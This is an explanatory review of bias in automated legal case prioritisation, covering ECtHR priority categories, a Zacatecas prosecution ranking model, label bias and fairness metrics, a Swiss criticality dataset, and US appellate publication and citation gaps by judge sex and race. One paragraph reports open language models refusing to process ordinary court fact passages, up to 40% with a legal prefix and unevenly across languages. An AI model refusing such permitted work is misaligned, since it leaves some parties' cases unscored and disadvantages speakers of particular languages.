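# Bias and Protected Characteristics in Automated Legal Case Prioritisation

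## How past decisions become a ranking of new cases

Case prioritisation means deciding which pending cases a court or public agency handles first, who handles them, and how much scrutiny each one gets. Judges, registrars and clerks have long done this by hand. Automated prioritisation gives part of the sorting to software, usually a classifier, which is a model that learns from labelled examples to assign a case to a category or give it a score. The examples come from archived cases and the records of how people handled them. If staff moved some people's cases along more readily for reasons related to sex, race, nationality, age or disability rather than to the cases themselves, a classifier trained on their decisions will tend to do the same.

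Courts usually try automated prioritisation because of backlogs. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to a hearing "within a reasonable time", and a court with years of pending work cannot give everyone that at once. Triage and case allocation were among the first tasks courts gave to AI, as Peluso Lopes notes in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (2025). The order in which a court takes cases matters a good deal to the people waiting. The European Court of Human Rights cut its backlog from 160,000 cases in 2011 to 65,000 a decade later, as Csúri reported in *ECtHR* (2021), during reforms that included a seven-category priority policy. But *Court that matters*, the Court's strategy paper, reported 17,800 applications in category IV that might well succeed, and those took five to six years on average.

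### Importance, urgency and likely outcome

Under Rule 41 of the European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (2025), the order of cases depends on "the importance and urgency of the issues raised". *The Court's Priority Policy* (2017) sorts cases into categories that also take likely outcome into account. Category I is based on urgency and covers cases involving a risk to the applicant's life or health, detention that results from the alleged violation, or a child's well-being. Category II is based mostly on importance and includes cases that could have major implications for national legal systems. The lower categories depend on the probable outcome, with Category IV for "potentially well-founded" applications and Category VII for those that are "manifestly inadmissible".

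A developer could train a model to predict any of these, but each needs its own label, which is the recorded answer the model learns to reproduce. A model that predicts one well can predict another poorly. For example, an applicant with months to live may have a legally routine claim, while a test case on a tax statute may affect thousands of people but could wait a year without harm. Predicting the outcome is a research field called legal judgment prediction, and it becomes prioritisation only when someone uses the prediction to decide which file to open next.

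Importance is probably the slipperiest of the three. In March 2021 the Strasbourg court introduced a category of "impact" cases, and within months Strasbourg Observers (2021), a blog about the Court, carried an argument that pending cases brought by academics met the Court's own definition and ought to have had priority. The Court and its critics were reading the same words. A classifier trained on the Court's choices would reproduce the Court's side of that disagreement, and nothing in the data would mark it as disputed. (Researchers in Switzerland use a different stand-in for importance, whether a court published the decision as a leading one.)

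A high rank can help or harm a person, depending on what the queue is for. A claimant benefits from an earlier hearing, but going first is a burden for someone facing an inspection, a prosecution or a removal order. In an enforcement queue, people don't want a positive prediction, and the group whose cases the model misses is better off. Readers of fairness statistics usually assume that a positive prediction is desirable.

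### From archive to queue

One example is a model that Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues built with the state prosecutor's office in Zacatecas, Mexico, and describe in *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance* (2026). It was built for the unit that takes in new complaints, and it ranks investigations rather than court hearings. In August 2024 the office's case system held over 234,000 files, about 55,000 of them still open from earlier years. On average, 1,831 new cases arrived each month, while staff closed 746 and resolved another 217 by alternative means such as settlement.

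As its label, the team chose whether a case leaves the unit within six months, either because prosecutors can do nothing more with it or because another unit takes it over. The label does not account for the gravity of the offence or the complainant's need for an answer. It is practical because the system already records the outcome for old files, so nobody has to read them again.

To train the model, the team turned each file into features, such as the number and timing of logged events, the days since the last event, the type of crime, and the assigned lawyer's caseload and closure record. They compared several kinds of classifier, and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, did best. For each test date, they trained the model only on data that existed by then.

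The trained model estimates the probability that each open case will leave the unit within six months. Sorting the cases by this probability produces the queue, and the top 300 each week form the work list. In tests on past data, about 74% of the top 300 left within six months, compared with 26% of 300 cases drawn at random. A cruder ranking, based on how often each type of crime had closed in the past, did no better than the random draw.

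Lowering the cut-off score helps the model catch more of the cases that deserve attention, but also more that don't. *Man and Machine* (2026), Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of research on AI in judicial decisions, describes the choice of cut-off as normative, not empirical. In Zacatecas, the office's capacity largely determines the cut-off for the list of highest-scoring cases. There is also a list of the 1,000 cases with the lowest scores, and the team estimates that nearly a third of those have passed the legal time limit for prosecution. Staff are to review them for possible closure. The same score can therefore bring attention to one complainant's case and help to end another's, although prosecutors keep full discretion over both lists. The team plans a randomised trial of the list of highest-scoring cases.

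Cases that are already moving rank high because the model's strongest single predictor was the number of times in the past year that a transfer between units had restarted the file in the system. Sobrino and colleagues warn that the model may favour the crime types, places and procedural routes that moved faster in the past. In their first fairness checks, results differed between municipalities and were least stable in the smaller ones, while most crime types looked fairly balanced. These checks do not show how the ranking treats women, Indigenous complainants or people with disabilities.

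### Discrimination, and priority that the law requires

A protected characteristic is an attribute, such as sex, race, age or disability, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of such an attribute. Finland's non-discrimination tribunal found it in a credit-scoring system that gave men fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. Indirect discrimination is less obvious. It arises when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and whoever applies the rule cannot justify it as a proportionate way to a legitimate aim. (The nearest American concept is disparate impact.)

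In 2020, a court in Bologna found indirect discrimination in a ranking used by the delivery company Deliveroo. The company gave riders earlier or later access to shifts according to a score, which it lowered when they missed a booked session, whatever the reason. Riders who went on strike therefore fell in the ranking, although nobody had programmed the software to penalise trade unionists. A court that ranked cases by recent activity in the file, or by district, could face the same objection.

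A model sometimes needs to know a party's age or health, because the law can make them grounds for an earlier trial. *Section 36* of the California Code of Civil Procedure (2024) requires a court to give an early trial to a party over 70 who has a substantial interest in the case and whose health is such that waiting would prejudice that interest. The trial must then start within 120 days, with narrow exceptions. Judges may also advance a case when medical documents raise substantial doubt that a party will live another six months.

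In California, age alone is not enough to get a case priority. In a *Tentative Ruling* (2026) of the Superior Court of Santa Barbara, a judge refused preference to an 86-year-old cyclist with lymphoma and a history of brain haemorrhage, because his lawyer's declaration did not explain how waiting would damage his case. In Brazil, by contrast, *Lei nº 10.741, de 2003*, published by the Senado Federal, gives priority at every level of court to parties aged 60 or over, who need only prove their age.

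A model without access to age or illness could not be used to apply either law. Withholding a protected characteristic from a model can also hurt the people this is meant to protect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point to evidence that risk tools which treat women like men can overstate women's likelihood of reoffending.

### Where bias enters

Removing a protected characteristic from the data does not make a model blind to it, because other features reveal it. Hardt, Price and Srebro explained this in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which also supplied one of the standard fairness measures. A feature that carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it is a proxy. Surnames and postcodes are familiar examples, but several features together can reveal a characteristic even when none does so alone.

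The labels may be worse. Label bias is a systematic gap, differing between groups, between the recorded label and what it is meant to represent. If clerks recognised urgency more readily in well-drafted applications, and one group could less often afford lawyers, too few of that group's urgent cases would be recorded as urgent. A model trained on biased labels learns the bias. *LLMPR* (2025), which presents a model for ranking petitions to Indian courts by importance, suggests that quick automated ranking can cancel out manual bias. It may well do so when the bias comes from a clerk's mood on a given day rather than from the labels.

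A group is under-represented when the data contains too few examples of it for the model to learn from. In *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026), a review of the British evidence, Sargeant points out that many people's legal problems never reach an adviser or a court. Those problems leave no file, so even a complete archive misses them.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) directly compared how much each of these matters. Using seven public datasets, on subjects from income and credit to reoffending and chest X-rays, they deliberately damaged the training data and tested the models on undamaged data. Their main measure was the gap between groups in the true-positive rate, the share of truly positive cases that the model finds.

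On the income data, where "positive" means high earnings, the gap between men and women began at 8 percentage points. Removing 80% of the women from the training data widened it to 9, and it reached 21 only when every woman was removed. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners also widened it to 21, and relabelling all the high-earning women widened it to 55.

The damage depended on how well other features acted as proxies for the protected characteristic. To measure this, Ceccon and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict the characteristic from the rest of the data, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.93 for gender in the income data but only 0.69 for race in the reoffending data, where even the heaviest relabelling did not widen the gap. When features reveal little about group membership, the error cannot be confined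 to one group, so the model misses more positive cases in both.

They also conclude, more surprisingly, that when a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive cases are labelled negative, it may be better to leave that group out of the training data. This held in six of eight comparisons, but in five of those six the difference was no larger than its own standard deviation, so it is weak evidence for leaving any group out. The evidence is stronger for the broader result that more data on a group helps little if the labels are wrong. None of these datasets comes from a court's queue, and the experiments used a fixed rate of wrong labels, whereas the rate at which clerks overlook cases varies.

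The last stage is feedback, which begins once the model is in use. In a system like the one in Zacatecas, a listed file may get attention, which produces logged events that raise its score. A case that the list helped to finish then becomes a positive example the next time someone trains the model, so the model learns partly from its own rankings. Ceccon and colleagues note that labels produced partly by machine are especially likely to compound existing bias.

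### A worked example

Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 past cases, 200 of which deserved priority. The court marked 160 of A's cases and 100 of B's as priorities, all of them deserving, so it missed 40 deserving cases in group A and 100 in group B. A model that copied this record perfectly, including any proxies in it, would repeat those omissions.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
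| Past cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases that deserved priority | 200 | 200 |
| Cases the court marked | 160 | 100 |
| Share of marked cases the model finds | 100% | 100% |
| Share of deserving cases the model finds | 80% | 50% |
| Share of all cases the model puts first | 16% | 10% |

An auditor can see the court's marks but not which cases deserved priority. Measured against the marks, the model is 100% accurate in both groups. Its group disparity, the spread of accuracy across groups, is therefore zero, and it passes any test that defines fairness as equal accuracy, as some legal benchmarks do. When measured against which cases deserved priority, the model is 96% accurate for A and 90% for B. Even these figures overstate its performance, because most cases in both groups deserve no priority and are easy to get right.

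The more searching measure comes from Hardt and colleagues. Equalised odds requires that, among cases with the same label, the prediction should not depend on the group. Write Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the recorded label and G for the group, with 1 meaning priority. The requirement is then:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0.

With y = 1, this compares true-positive rates. With y = 0, it compares false-positive rates, the share of cases without the label that the model still puts first. Equal opportunity, a looser standard from the same paper, requires only equal true-positive rates. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a widely used software toolkit, defines the equalised odds difference as the larger of the true-positive and false-positive gaps. In the example, both true-positive rates are 100% and both false-positive rates are 0%, so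 the difference is zero, but it would be 30 percentage points if measured against what the cases deserved.

This is deliberate, because Hardt and colleagues wanted a standard that a perfect predictor would always meet. Their running example was loan default, where the label records whether the borrower repaid. A priority mark instead records someone's opinion that a case should go first, so a model can meet the standard by agreeing with that opinion, however biased it was. Fairlearn gives the same warning about this measure: when the history is biased, the original labels "may hold little value".

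The demographic parity difference leaves the labels out. It is the gap between groups in the share of cases that get the positive prediction:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)|

Here the difference is 16% minus 10%, or 6 percentage points, and it is the only one of these measures that shows a gap. But the auditor can't tell from it whether the gap is justified. If, in a different court, only 160 of A's cases and 100 of B's deserved priority and the staff marked every one correctly, the auditor would have exactly the same numbers.

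The law also provides no formula for settling the matter. B's rate is 62.5% of A's, below the 80% threshold of the "four-fifths rule" that some developers use as a fairness test. But that rule comes from American employment law, and Fairlearn says it has no validity elsewhere. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a tutorial on these measures, describes demographic parity as only very loosely inspired by indirect discrimination and says that meeting it does not show legal compliance.

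Forcing the gap closed can also go wrong. Suppose the court orders the model to put 60 more of B's cases first, so that both groups stand at 16%. If the model picks them at random from B's 900 unmarked cases, about 7 of the 60 will be deserving. The groups then have equal rates, but the share of B's deserving cases that the model finds rises only from 50% to 53%. If the model somehow picks 60 deserving cases, it finds 80% of the deserving cases in both groups, and the injustice between them is gone. Yet either way the auditor's equalised odds difference worsens from zero to 6.7 points, because each of the 60 counts as a false positive against the old marks.

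The same problem appears in image segmentation, where models outline objects in pictures. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested such models using labels that the researchers had corrupted for one group, while keeping clean copies. When they raised the level of corruption from 50% to 75% on a set of face photographs, the performance gap measured against the corrupted labels shrank from 11.4% to 10.0%, but the gap measured against the clean labels grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. The paper calls this the "biased ruler effect". Pictures differ greatly from case files, but a court is in a worse position than these researchers because it has no clean labels to check against.

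Feedback would widen the gap between the groups without changing the audit result. If next year the staff look only at cases the model puts forward, and of those again overlook a fifth of the deserving cases in group A and half in group B, the new record will hold 128 of every 200 deserving cases in group A and 50 of every 200 in group B. A model that copies the new record perfectly will again have an equalised odds difference of zero.

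Evidence from outside the record would help. A court could have people reread a random sample of the cases it did not mark, without telling them which group each case belongs to. In the example, they would find that about 5 in every 100 of A's unmarked cases deserved priority, and about 11 in every 100 of B's. In the imaginary court that made no mistakes, they would find none in either group. Rereading takes staff time, which a court with a backlog lacks, and the rereaders may share the blind spots of the people who marked the cases. Sargeant observes that legal data rarely contain a ground truth, and that systematic bias can be hard to tell apart from valid legal reasoning. That review found no UK study that had measured how AI-assisted processes in the justice system affect different groups.

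## A Swiss dataset for ranking cases by importance

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court hears appeals from the courts of 26 cantons. It publishes a small share of its judgments separately as leading decisions, which lawyers and judges rely on when they interpret the law. In *From Citations to Criticality*, Stern, Kawamura and colleagues (2025) used the court's selection of these decisions to build a public dataset for training classifiers to rank cases by importance. The dataset contains 138,531 of the court's cases from 2002 to 2023, of which 85,167 are in German, 45,451 in French and 7,913 in Italian. The project began as Stern's bachelor's thesis, *Criticality Prediction and Information Retrieval in Swiss Legal Data* (2023). Stern did not expect outstanding results and wanted to show that the language models of the time could not yet do the task.

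The models try to predict what the team calls criticality, a case's potential to influence later decisions. This is a form of importance and has no connection with urgency. (Stern and colleagues compare their aim to triage in an emergency room, but emergency staff sort patients mainly by urgency.)

They suggest that a court could use the predictions to decide which cases to hear sooner, or which to give to more experienced judges. *One Law, Many Languages* (Stern, Rasiah and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by much the same team, describes a possible future in which low-priority cases go to automated systems and high-priority ones to human judges. A party whose case the model underrated would then wait longer and not have a human judge.

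### Two labels for importance

The simpler label classifies a case as critical if the court also published it as a leading decision, and as non-critical otherwise. The president of the relevant department of the court chooses the leading decisions, usually because they interpret the law in a new way. Of the 26,239 cases that the team used to test predictions from the facts, 950 (3.6%) were critical.

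The finer label sorts leading decisions into four bands, according to how often the court's judgments cite them, with a discount for age:

score = count × (year − 2002 + 1) / (2023 − 2002 + 1)

The quartiles of this score separate the bands, from critical-1 at the bottom to critical-4 at the top.

In the formula, "year" must mean the year of the decision, although the wording in *One Law, Many Languages* suggests the year of each citation. This follows from an appendix to the later paper, where Stern and colleagues explain that the "+1" stops cases from 2002 getting a weight of zero. A 2012 decision with 120 citations therefore scores 120 × 11/22, or 60.

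The two readings can put decisions in a very different order. Suppose that judges cite each of three decisions ten times a year, from the year of the decision to the end of 2023:

| Year of decision | Citations | Score using the decision's year | Score using each citation's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 220 | 10 | 115 |
| 2012 | 120 | 60 | 90 |
| 2023 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Under the interpretation that the appendix supports, the 2012 decision scores six times as high as the other two, although judges cite all three at the same rate. Real citations are less regular, but the label will still reflect a decision's date as well as its influence.

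The citation label can't make up for omissions in the publication label, because only leading decisions get a citation score. If a department president did not select an important judgment as a leading decision, it stays non-critical however often later judges cite it. The models in the experiments also sorted only leading decisions into bands, so a court using such a model on new complaints would first have to know which ones would produce leading decisions.

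Stern and colleagues see it as an advantage that an algorithm derives their labels, whereas legal experts assign importance scores by hand at the European Court of Human Rights, which takes a lot of work and leaves room for subjective judgment. The algorithm saves work and made a much larger dataset possible, but it only collects choices that people had already made. A department president's decision to publish is as much a matter of judgment as an expert's score, and evidence from US federal appeals courts suggests that publication and citation vary with the judge's gender and race. Stern and colleagues discussed their labels at length with lawyers but still describe the task as "somewhat artificial".

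### Facts that the court wrote itself

A Swiss judgment has a section on the facts and a section of considerations, which sets out the court's legal reasoning. For the prioritisation task, the models receive only the facts, because a court choosing its next case has not yet written the considerations. A separate task, identifying leading decisions after judgment, uses the considerations.

Even the facts section doesn't exist when a complaint arrives. According to *One Law, Many Languages*, a clerk usually writes it after the court has assigned the case to a chamber, informed the defendant and researched the law. The dataset doesn't include complaints, so the team uses the facts section as the closest available substitute. The section is condensed, because statements of fact become more general and summarised at each level of appeal, and this is the highest court in the country.

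This probably makes the task easier than the real one. A clerk who has already researched the law knows which details matter, and may write more fully about a case that looks significant. The model's predictions could then reflect the clerk's opinion of the case.

Using clerks' summaries in place of complaints could also hide a source of bias. Someone without a lawyer, or writing in a second language, may make the legal issue hard to find or leave it out. A clerk's summary removes many of these flaws. A model that treated everyone equally when given clerks' summaries might still rank badly drafted complaints too low, and nobody could discover this without testing the model on the complaints themselves.

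### How well the models did

Critical cases are so rare that ordinary accuracy would be misleading. A model that called every case non-critical would be right 96.4% of the time but would find no critical cases. Stern and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories with equal weight. A category's F1 score combines precision (the share of the model's predictions of that category that are right) with recall (the share of cases in that category that the model finds). The model that calls every case non-critical gets 98.2 for non-critical cases and 0 for critical ones, so its macro-F1 is 49.1.

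The team fine-tuned 13 small language models, training them further on labelled cases from 2002 to 2015, and tested them on cases from 2018 to 2022. The team also prompted two larger models, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, without fine-tuning, on a sample of up to 1,000 cases from 2016 and 2017.

| Macro-F1 | Leading decision, from facts | Leading decision, from considerations | Citation band, from facts | Citation band, from considerations |
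|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 36.2 | 36.0 | 24.1 | 25.7 |
| Always the commonest category | 49.1 | 49.2 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Best fine-tuned model | 58.1 | 70.8 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 | 16.7 |
| LLaMA-2 | 45.2 | 26.6 | 7.0 | 8.5 |

The score of 58.1 came from a model that the team had pre-trained on Swiss legal texts and adapted to read long documents. It is clearly better than 49.1, but its practical meaning for a queue is hard to picture. A model could get this score, for example, by flagging 2,240 of the 26,239 test cases, of which 340 are critical, and missing the other 610 critical cases. A random draw of 2,240 cases would catch about 81 critical ones, so such a model does better than chance, but it would still miss nearly two-thirds of the future leading decisions.

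The best model at predicting the citation label from a case's facts scored 25.8, against 24.1 for random guessing. Its scores had a standard deviation of 7.8 between training runs, so the difference could easily be chance. Ten of the 13 fine-tuned models did worse than random guessing.

The scores by language are worse still for the citation label. Each overall score is a harmonic mean of the scores in German, French and Italian. Stern and colleagues chose this average because it gives extra weight to low scores, and so favours models that do reasonably well in every language. Only three fine-tuned models beat random guessing:

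| Citation band, from facts | German | French | Italian | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-Swiss-RoBERTa (large) | 23.0 | 21.3 | 38.7 | 25.8 |
| SwissBERT | 23.8 | 20.3 | 39.4 | 25.7 |
| XLM-R (large) | 22.5 | 19.7 | 36.2 | 24.4 |

All three lead because of their Italian scores. In German and French, the languages of 94% of the cases, they scored below random guessing's overall score of 24.1. The test set for this label has only 725 cases. If Italian has the same share there as in the whole dataset, about 40 of them are in Italian, spread over four bands, so a few lucky guesses could change the Italian score a lot. Nobody seems to have shown yet that a model can predict citation bands from the facts.

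The order is different for the leading-decision label. The best model scored 60.7 in German, 58.3 in French and 55.5 in Italian, and 12 of the 13 fine-tuned models did best in German, probably because most of the training cases are in German. The languages a model was trained on before fine-tuning seem to matter less, since BLOOM also did best in German even though its earlier training data included none.

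These gaps are differences in accuracy between language groups, and an auditor can't tell from them whether the model prioritises Italian-language cases less often than it should. The auditor would also need the share of cases flagged and the error rates for each language, but Stern and colleagues report only macro-F1.

The models are also old. The team tested the version of GPT-3.5 available in June 2023, and every model they fine-tuned had fewer than 600 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of late 2026. They concluded that small specialised models beat large general ones on this task, but the two large models in that comparison were not fine-tuned and are now several generations out of date.

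Researchers have since tried newer models on this court's texts, though apparently not on its criticality labels. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) measured how often four open models refused to respond to 1,652 passages from the facts sections of 200 judgments. Llama 3.1 refused 19.0% of the time with a plain prompt, and 40.3% when the prompt began with a prefix invoking a supreme court. With the prefix, Apertus refused 19.3% of passages in French but only 2.5% in German. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 hardly refused at all. In a ranking system, a refused case would get no score, and with a model like Apertus this would happen more often to French speakers.

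### What the data can reveal about bias

In their ethics statement, Stern and colleagues warn that a classifier could perpetuate biases from legal history, and they leave measures against such bias to future work. They write that gender, race and other protected characteristics should not influence priority. This is too broad as a rule for all prioritisation, since Brazilian law gives older parties priority. It makes more sense for a label like theirs, because a party's age or sex has no obvious bearing on whether a judgment will shape the law.

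The paper reports no test of whether the models follow this principle, and the published data would make such a test difficult. The *Dataset Card for Criticality Prediction*, which accompanies the download, lists fields for the language, year, chamber and area of law, and for the canton and court that the appeal came from. A researcher could use these to check whether a model misses more leading decisions from one canton than from another, and studies of outcome prediction at the same court have found accuracy gaps of this kind. The card lists no fields for sex, race, nationality, age or disability, and its "Discussion of Biases" section contains only a placeholder asking for more information.

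Some of the fields could act as proxies for protected characteristics. Canton is closely tied to language, and the area of law probably indicates something about the parties, since disability benefit disputes fall under social law and asylum cases under public law. If a model ranked social-law cases low, many people with disabilities would wait longer. The ranking might be accurate if those cases rarely become leading decisions, but the court would still have to ask whether that justifies the delay.

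The court removes parties' names before publication, so researchers can't use the usual name-substitution test, in which they replace only the name in a case file with one typical of another group and check whether the prediction changes. But the text can still reveal a party's sex and age. The sample case on the dataset card is in French and identifies one person only by initials, followed by "née le 14 février 1944". The feminine ending of "née" shows that she is a woman, and the date gives her age. Both are available to a model, although the dataset has no field for either.

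Researchers could use the same clues to estimate how often a model flags cases brought by women and by men. They could use software to pick out gendered words and dates of birth, and check a sample by hand to measure the software's mistakes. According to *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from Swiss law exams, Merane analysed the gender distribution in Swiss court decisions in 2021. Nobody seems to have done a similar analysis for the criticality labels.

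The closest later test, by Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca (2025) in *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments*, used 85,274 cases from the same court, in a dataset for a different task, predicting whether the court would approve or dismiss an appeal. They started from 70 English terms for people, all marked by experts as "dispreferred", translated them into the three languages, and added synonyms and gendered forms. They then checked whether each word appeared with dismissals or approvals more often than expected from the overall rates.

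The French word for "victim", *victime*, appeared 3,928 times in the training data, and 79.7% of those appearances were in dismissed cases, compared with an overall dismissal rate of 76.2%. The German word *Opfer* showed the same pattern. When Wehnert and colleagues looked at which words had influenced a trained model, they found that both words made it more likely to predict dismissal, including in cases that the court had approved. They concluded that these were language artefacts instead of social bias, because "victim" is a neutral word in a legal text.

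That conclusion is reasonable for "victim", but the method could not have ruled out social bias. Some results for other words conflict between languages. The German word for "housewife" was associated with approval and the Italian one with dismissal, and the words for "Arab" or "Arabic" split in the same way between German and French. Chance may explain part of this, because the team counted any result with a probability below 0.1 as significant, so up to one in ten harmless words could pass each test by luck. More importantly, a list of dispreferred terms does not cover the ordinary ways a judgment reveals who someone is, such as a feminine ending or a date of birth. Wehnert and colleagues plan to identify the parties in each case and check whether bias affected who won.

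### Importance scores at the European Court of Human Rights

Researchers had tried to predict a case's importance before the Swiss dataset existed. In *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) collected about 11,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, each with the importance score the Court gave it. The scores run from 1 for a key case to 4 for an unimportant one. Of these cases, 1,096 scored 1, 904 scored 2, 2,982 scored 3 and 6,496 scored 4.

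As in the Swiss experiments, the models received only the facts, in the Court's own words. Always predicting the most common score gave an average error of 0.369 points. Every trained model did worse, and the best, a version of the language model BERT adapted for long documents, had an average error of 0.437. But a method that gives every case the same score can't put cases in order, so Chalkidis and colleagues also measured how well the predicted order matched the Court's, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The adapted BERT reached 0.527.

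That is a moderate match, and more encouraging than anything in the Swiss results for citation bands, but the two can't be compared directly. Macro-F1 treats the four Swiss bands as unrelated categories, so mistaking a critical-4 case for a critical-3 counts the same as mistaking it for a critical-1, though the second mistake is much worse for a queue. It would have been useful for the Swiss paper to include a rank correlation as well. Chalkidis and colleagues concluded that the facts alone are not enough to predict importance, which may also depend on background knowledge such as the judges' experience or how rarely the Court finds a violation of a particular article.

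The scores also depend on things that nobody could know when an application arrives. The European Court of Human Rights' *HUDOC-ECHR FAQ* (2026), a guide to the Court's case database, defines the four levels as key cases, then levels 1, 2 and 3. Level 1 is for cases that make a significant contribution to the case law. Level 3 is for cases that simply apply it, but it also includes most cases that the parties settled. An application that raised a major new question would therefore usually count as unimportant if the government settled it. A model trained on these scores would partly learn which cases settle.

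The Court chooses key cases only from those decided since 1998, when it took its present form, so under its current definitions an older judgment, however famous, can be no higher than level 1. The training data that Chalkidis and colleagues used goes back to 1959. For recent cases, levels 1 to 3 are provisional until the Bureau (the Court's President, Vice-Presidents and Section Presidents) decides whether to make the case a key case.

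Chalkidis and colleagues tested for bias, but only on a different task, predicting whether the Court would find a violation. They replaced the names of people, places and organisations with general tags, then retrained and retested the models. The macro-F1 of the adapted BERT fell from 82.0 to 80.1, which they took as a sign of bias, while the scores of the other neural models designed for long texts hardly changed. The drop might also mean that some names carry legitimate information. For example, if a police station appears in many proven cases of ill-treatment, that is relevant to the next complaint about it.

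The European Court of Human Rights orders its pending cases using its priority policy and its category of "impact" cases, not these scores. By the time of its strategy paper, it had identified about 650 impact cases among its pending applications. Staff had to identify them before judgment, without knowing how a case would end or who would later cite it. Labels of this kind would suit a prioritisation model much better than publication or citation counts, although 650 positive examples is a small number to learn from.

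## Whose opinions are published and cited in US federal appeals courts

Publication and citation are neutral labels for importance only if they depend on the case and not on who wrote the decision. The US federal courts of appeals are a good place to check this. Each of the twelve regional courts, or circuits, normally hears cases in panels of three judges, one of whom writes the majority opinion and often signs it. The judges' sex and race are on public record, so researchers can compare how often opinions by different groups of judges are published and cited.

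A published opinion binds later panels in the same circuit. Judges in other circuits may ignore it, so they cite it only by choice.

### Citations from other circuits

In *Who Shapes the Law?*, Szmer, Moyer and colleagues (2023) counted these voluntary citations. They randomly sampled 30 published decisions per circuit per year from 2009 to 2016, which left 2,228 after they excluded unsigned opinions and a few other kinds. For each one, they counted how many decisions in other circuits cited it over the next five years.

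Some opinions deserve more citations than others, so the team controlled for the type of case, the number of lawyers and legal points, the readability of the text and whether a judge dissented. They also controlled for the opinion-writing judge's law school, years on the bench and ties to the Supreme Court and legal academia. They measured thoroughness by the number of earlier cases the opinion discussed in at least two paragraphs.

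With all this held equal, an opinion written by a woman had an expected 1.4 citations, about 14% fewer than the 1.63 for one written by a man. An average judge writes 53.5 opinions a year, so over ten years the difference comes to about 120 citations.

Szmer and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between Black and Latino judges as a whole and white judges, apparently because the first group includes men. When the team separated the sexes, opinions by Black women and Latinas drew 28% fewer citations than those by white men, or about 239 fewer over ten years. The gap for white women narrowly missed statistical significance and shrank during the period, while the gap for Black women and Latinas did not shrink. An audit that checked sex and race separately would have found the gap for women but missed that it was concentrated among Black women and Latinas.

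White judges who discussed more precedents at length were cited much more often, but the increase was much smaller for Black and Latino judges who did the same. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that citations depend only on the quality of a judge's work, although long discussions of precedent are only a rough sign of quality.

An earlier study of search-and-seizure cases by Hinkle and Nelson (2018), summarised by Szmer and colleagues, found no sign that white judges avoided citing judges from other groups, but women and judges from racial minorities were slightly more likely to cite members of their own group. If that holds generally, a group with few judges will receive few citations from its own members, even if nobody is prejudiced against it. The gap would then narrow as more members of the group became judges. Szmer and colleagues suggest that an increase in women judges may be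 one reason for the narrowing they saw, but the period they studied was too short to test this.

Legal search engines may widen the differences. Szmer and colleagues note that databases such as Westlaw may rank heavily cited opinions higher in search results, where lawyers and clerks are more likely to find and cite them. A label based on citations would then include the effects of an earlier ranking algorithm.

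### Which opinions the courts publish

Szmer and colleagues sampled only published opinions, so they could not test whether publication itself was neutral. Varsava tested this in a 2024 article, using 85,175 signed majority opinions from 2005 to 2017. An "unpublished" opinion is one that the court has marked as not for publication, so it does not bind later panels. Legal databases still carry these opinions.

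The judges on the panel decide whether to publish an opinion, often deferring to the judge who wrote it. They give no reasons, and the official criteria are vague. The Ninth Circuit, for example, publishes opinions on issues of "unique interest or substantial public importance".

Six of the circuits rarely or never sign unpublished opinions, so their authors can't be compared. The main analysis therefore covers 52,885 opinions from the other six circuits, which published 38% of them. Varsava controlled for circuit and year, subject, whether the panel was unanimous, and the author's experience, law school, seniority and political party (inferred from the president who appointed them).

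On average, the courts were 4.2 percentage points less likely to publish an opinion by a woman than a comparable one by a man, and 8.4 points less likely to publish one by a Black judge than by a white judge. These differences are large given that the overall publication rate is 38%. Varsava found no significant gap for a combined group of Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander judges.

The gaps varied widely between courts. In the Sixth Circuit, the gap was 12.2 points for women and 20.3 for Black judges. In the Fifth Circuit, by contrast, women's opinions were 6.4 points more likely to be published than men's, and in the Eleventh, Black judges had an advantage of 6.9 points. Some circuits have few women or Black judges, so the habits of one or two people could account for much of this variation. The gap for Black judges fell from 13.0 points in 2005–2008 to 5.5 in 2013–2017.

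Varsava then looked at citations, using a score based on PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages. A case scores highly if many cases cite it, especially if those cases are themselves much cited. On a percentile scale, opinions by women scored 1.4 points lower than those by men, and opinions by Black judges scored 2.8 points lower than those by white judges.

Both deficits disappeared when Varsava controlled for publication. Women's opinions then scored about the same as men's, and Black judges' opinions scored 0.7 points higher than white judges'. Publication raised an opinion's score by about 42 points, and Black judges' opinions were 8.4 percentage points less likely to be published. That gap should lower their average score by about 3.5 points, enough to explain all of their 2.8-point deficit.

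### How the two studies differ

Among published opinions alone, the two studies point in opposite directions:

| | Szmer and colleagues | Varsava |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions in the main analysis | 2,228, all published | 52,885, of which 38% published |
| Years | 2009–2016 | 2005–2017 |
| Courts | Twelve circuits | Six circuits |
| Measure of citation | Number of citing decisions in other circuits within five years | Percentile score based on citations from any case in the database |
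| Published opinions by women, compared with men's | 14% fewer citations | 0.8 points higher |
| Published opinions by judges of colour, compared with white judges' | No significant difference overall, but 28% fewer for Black women and Latinas than for white men | 2.4 points higher for Black judges |

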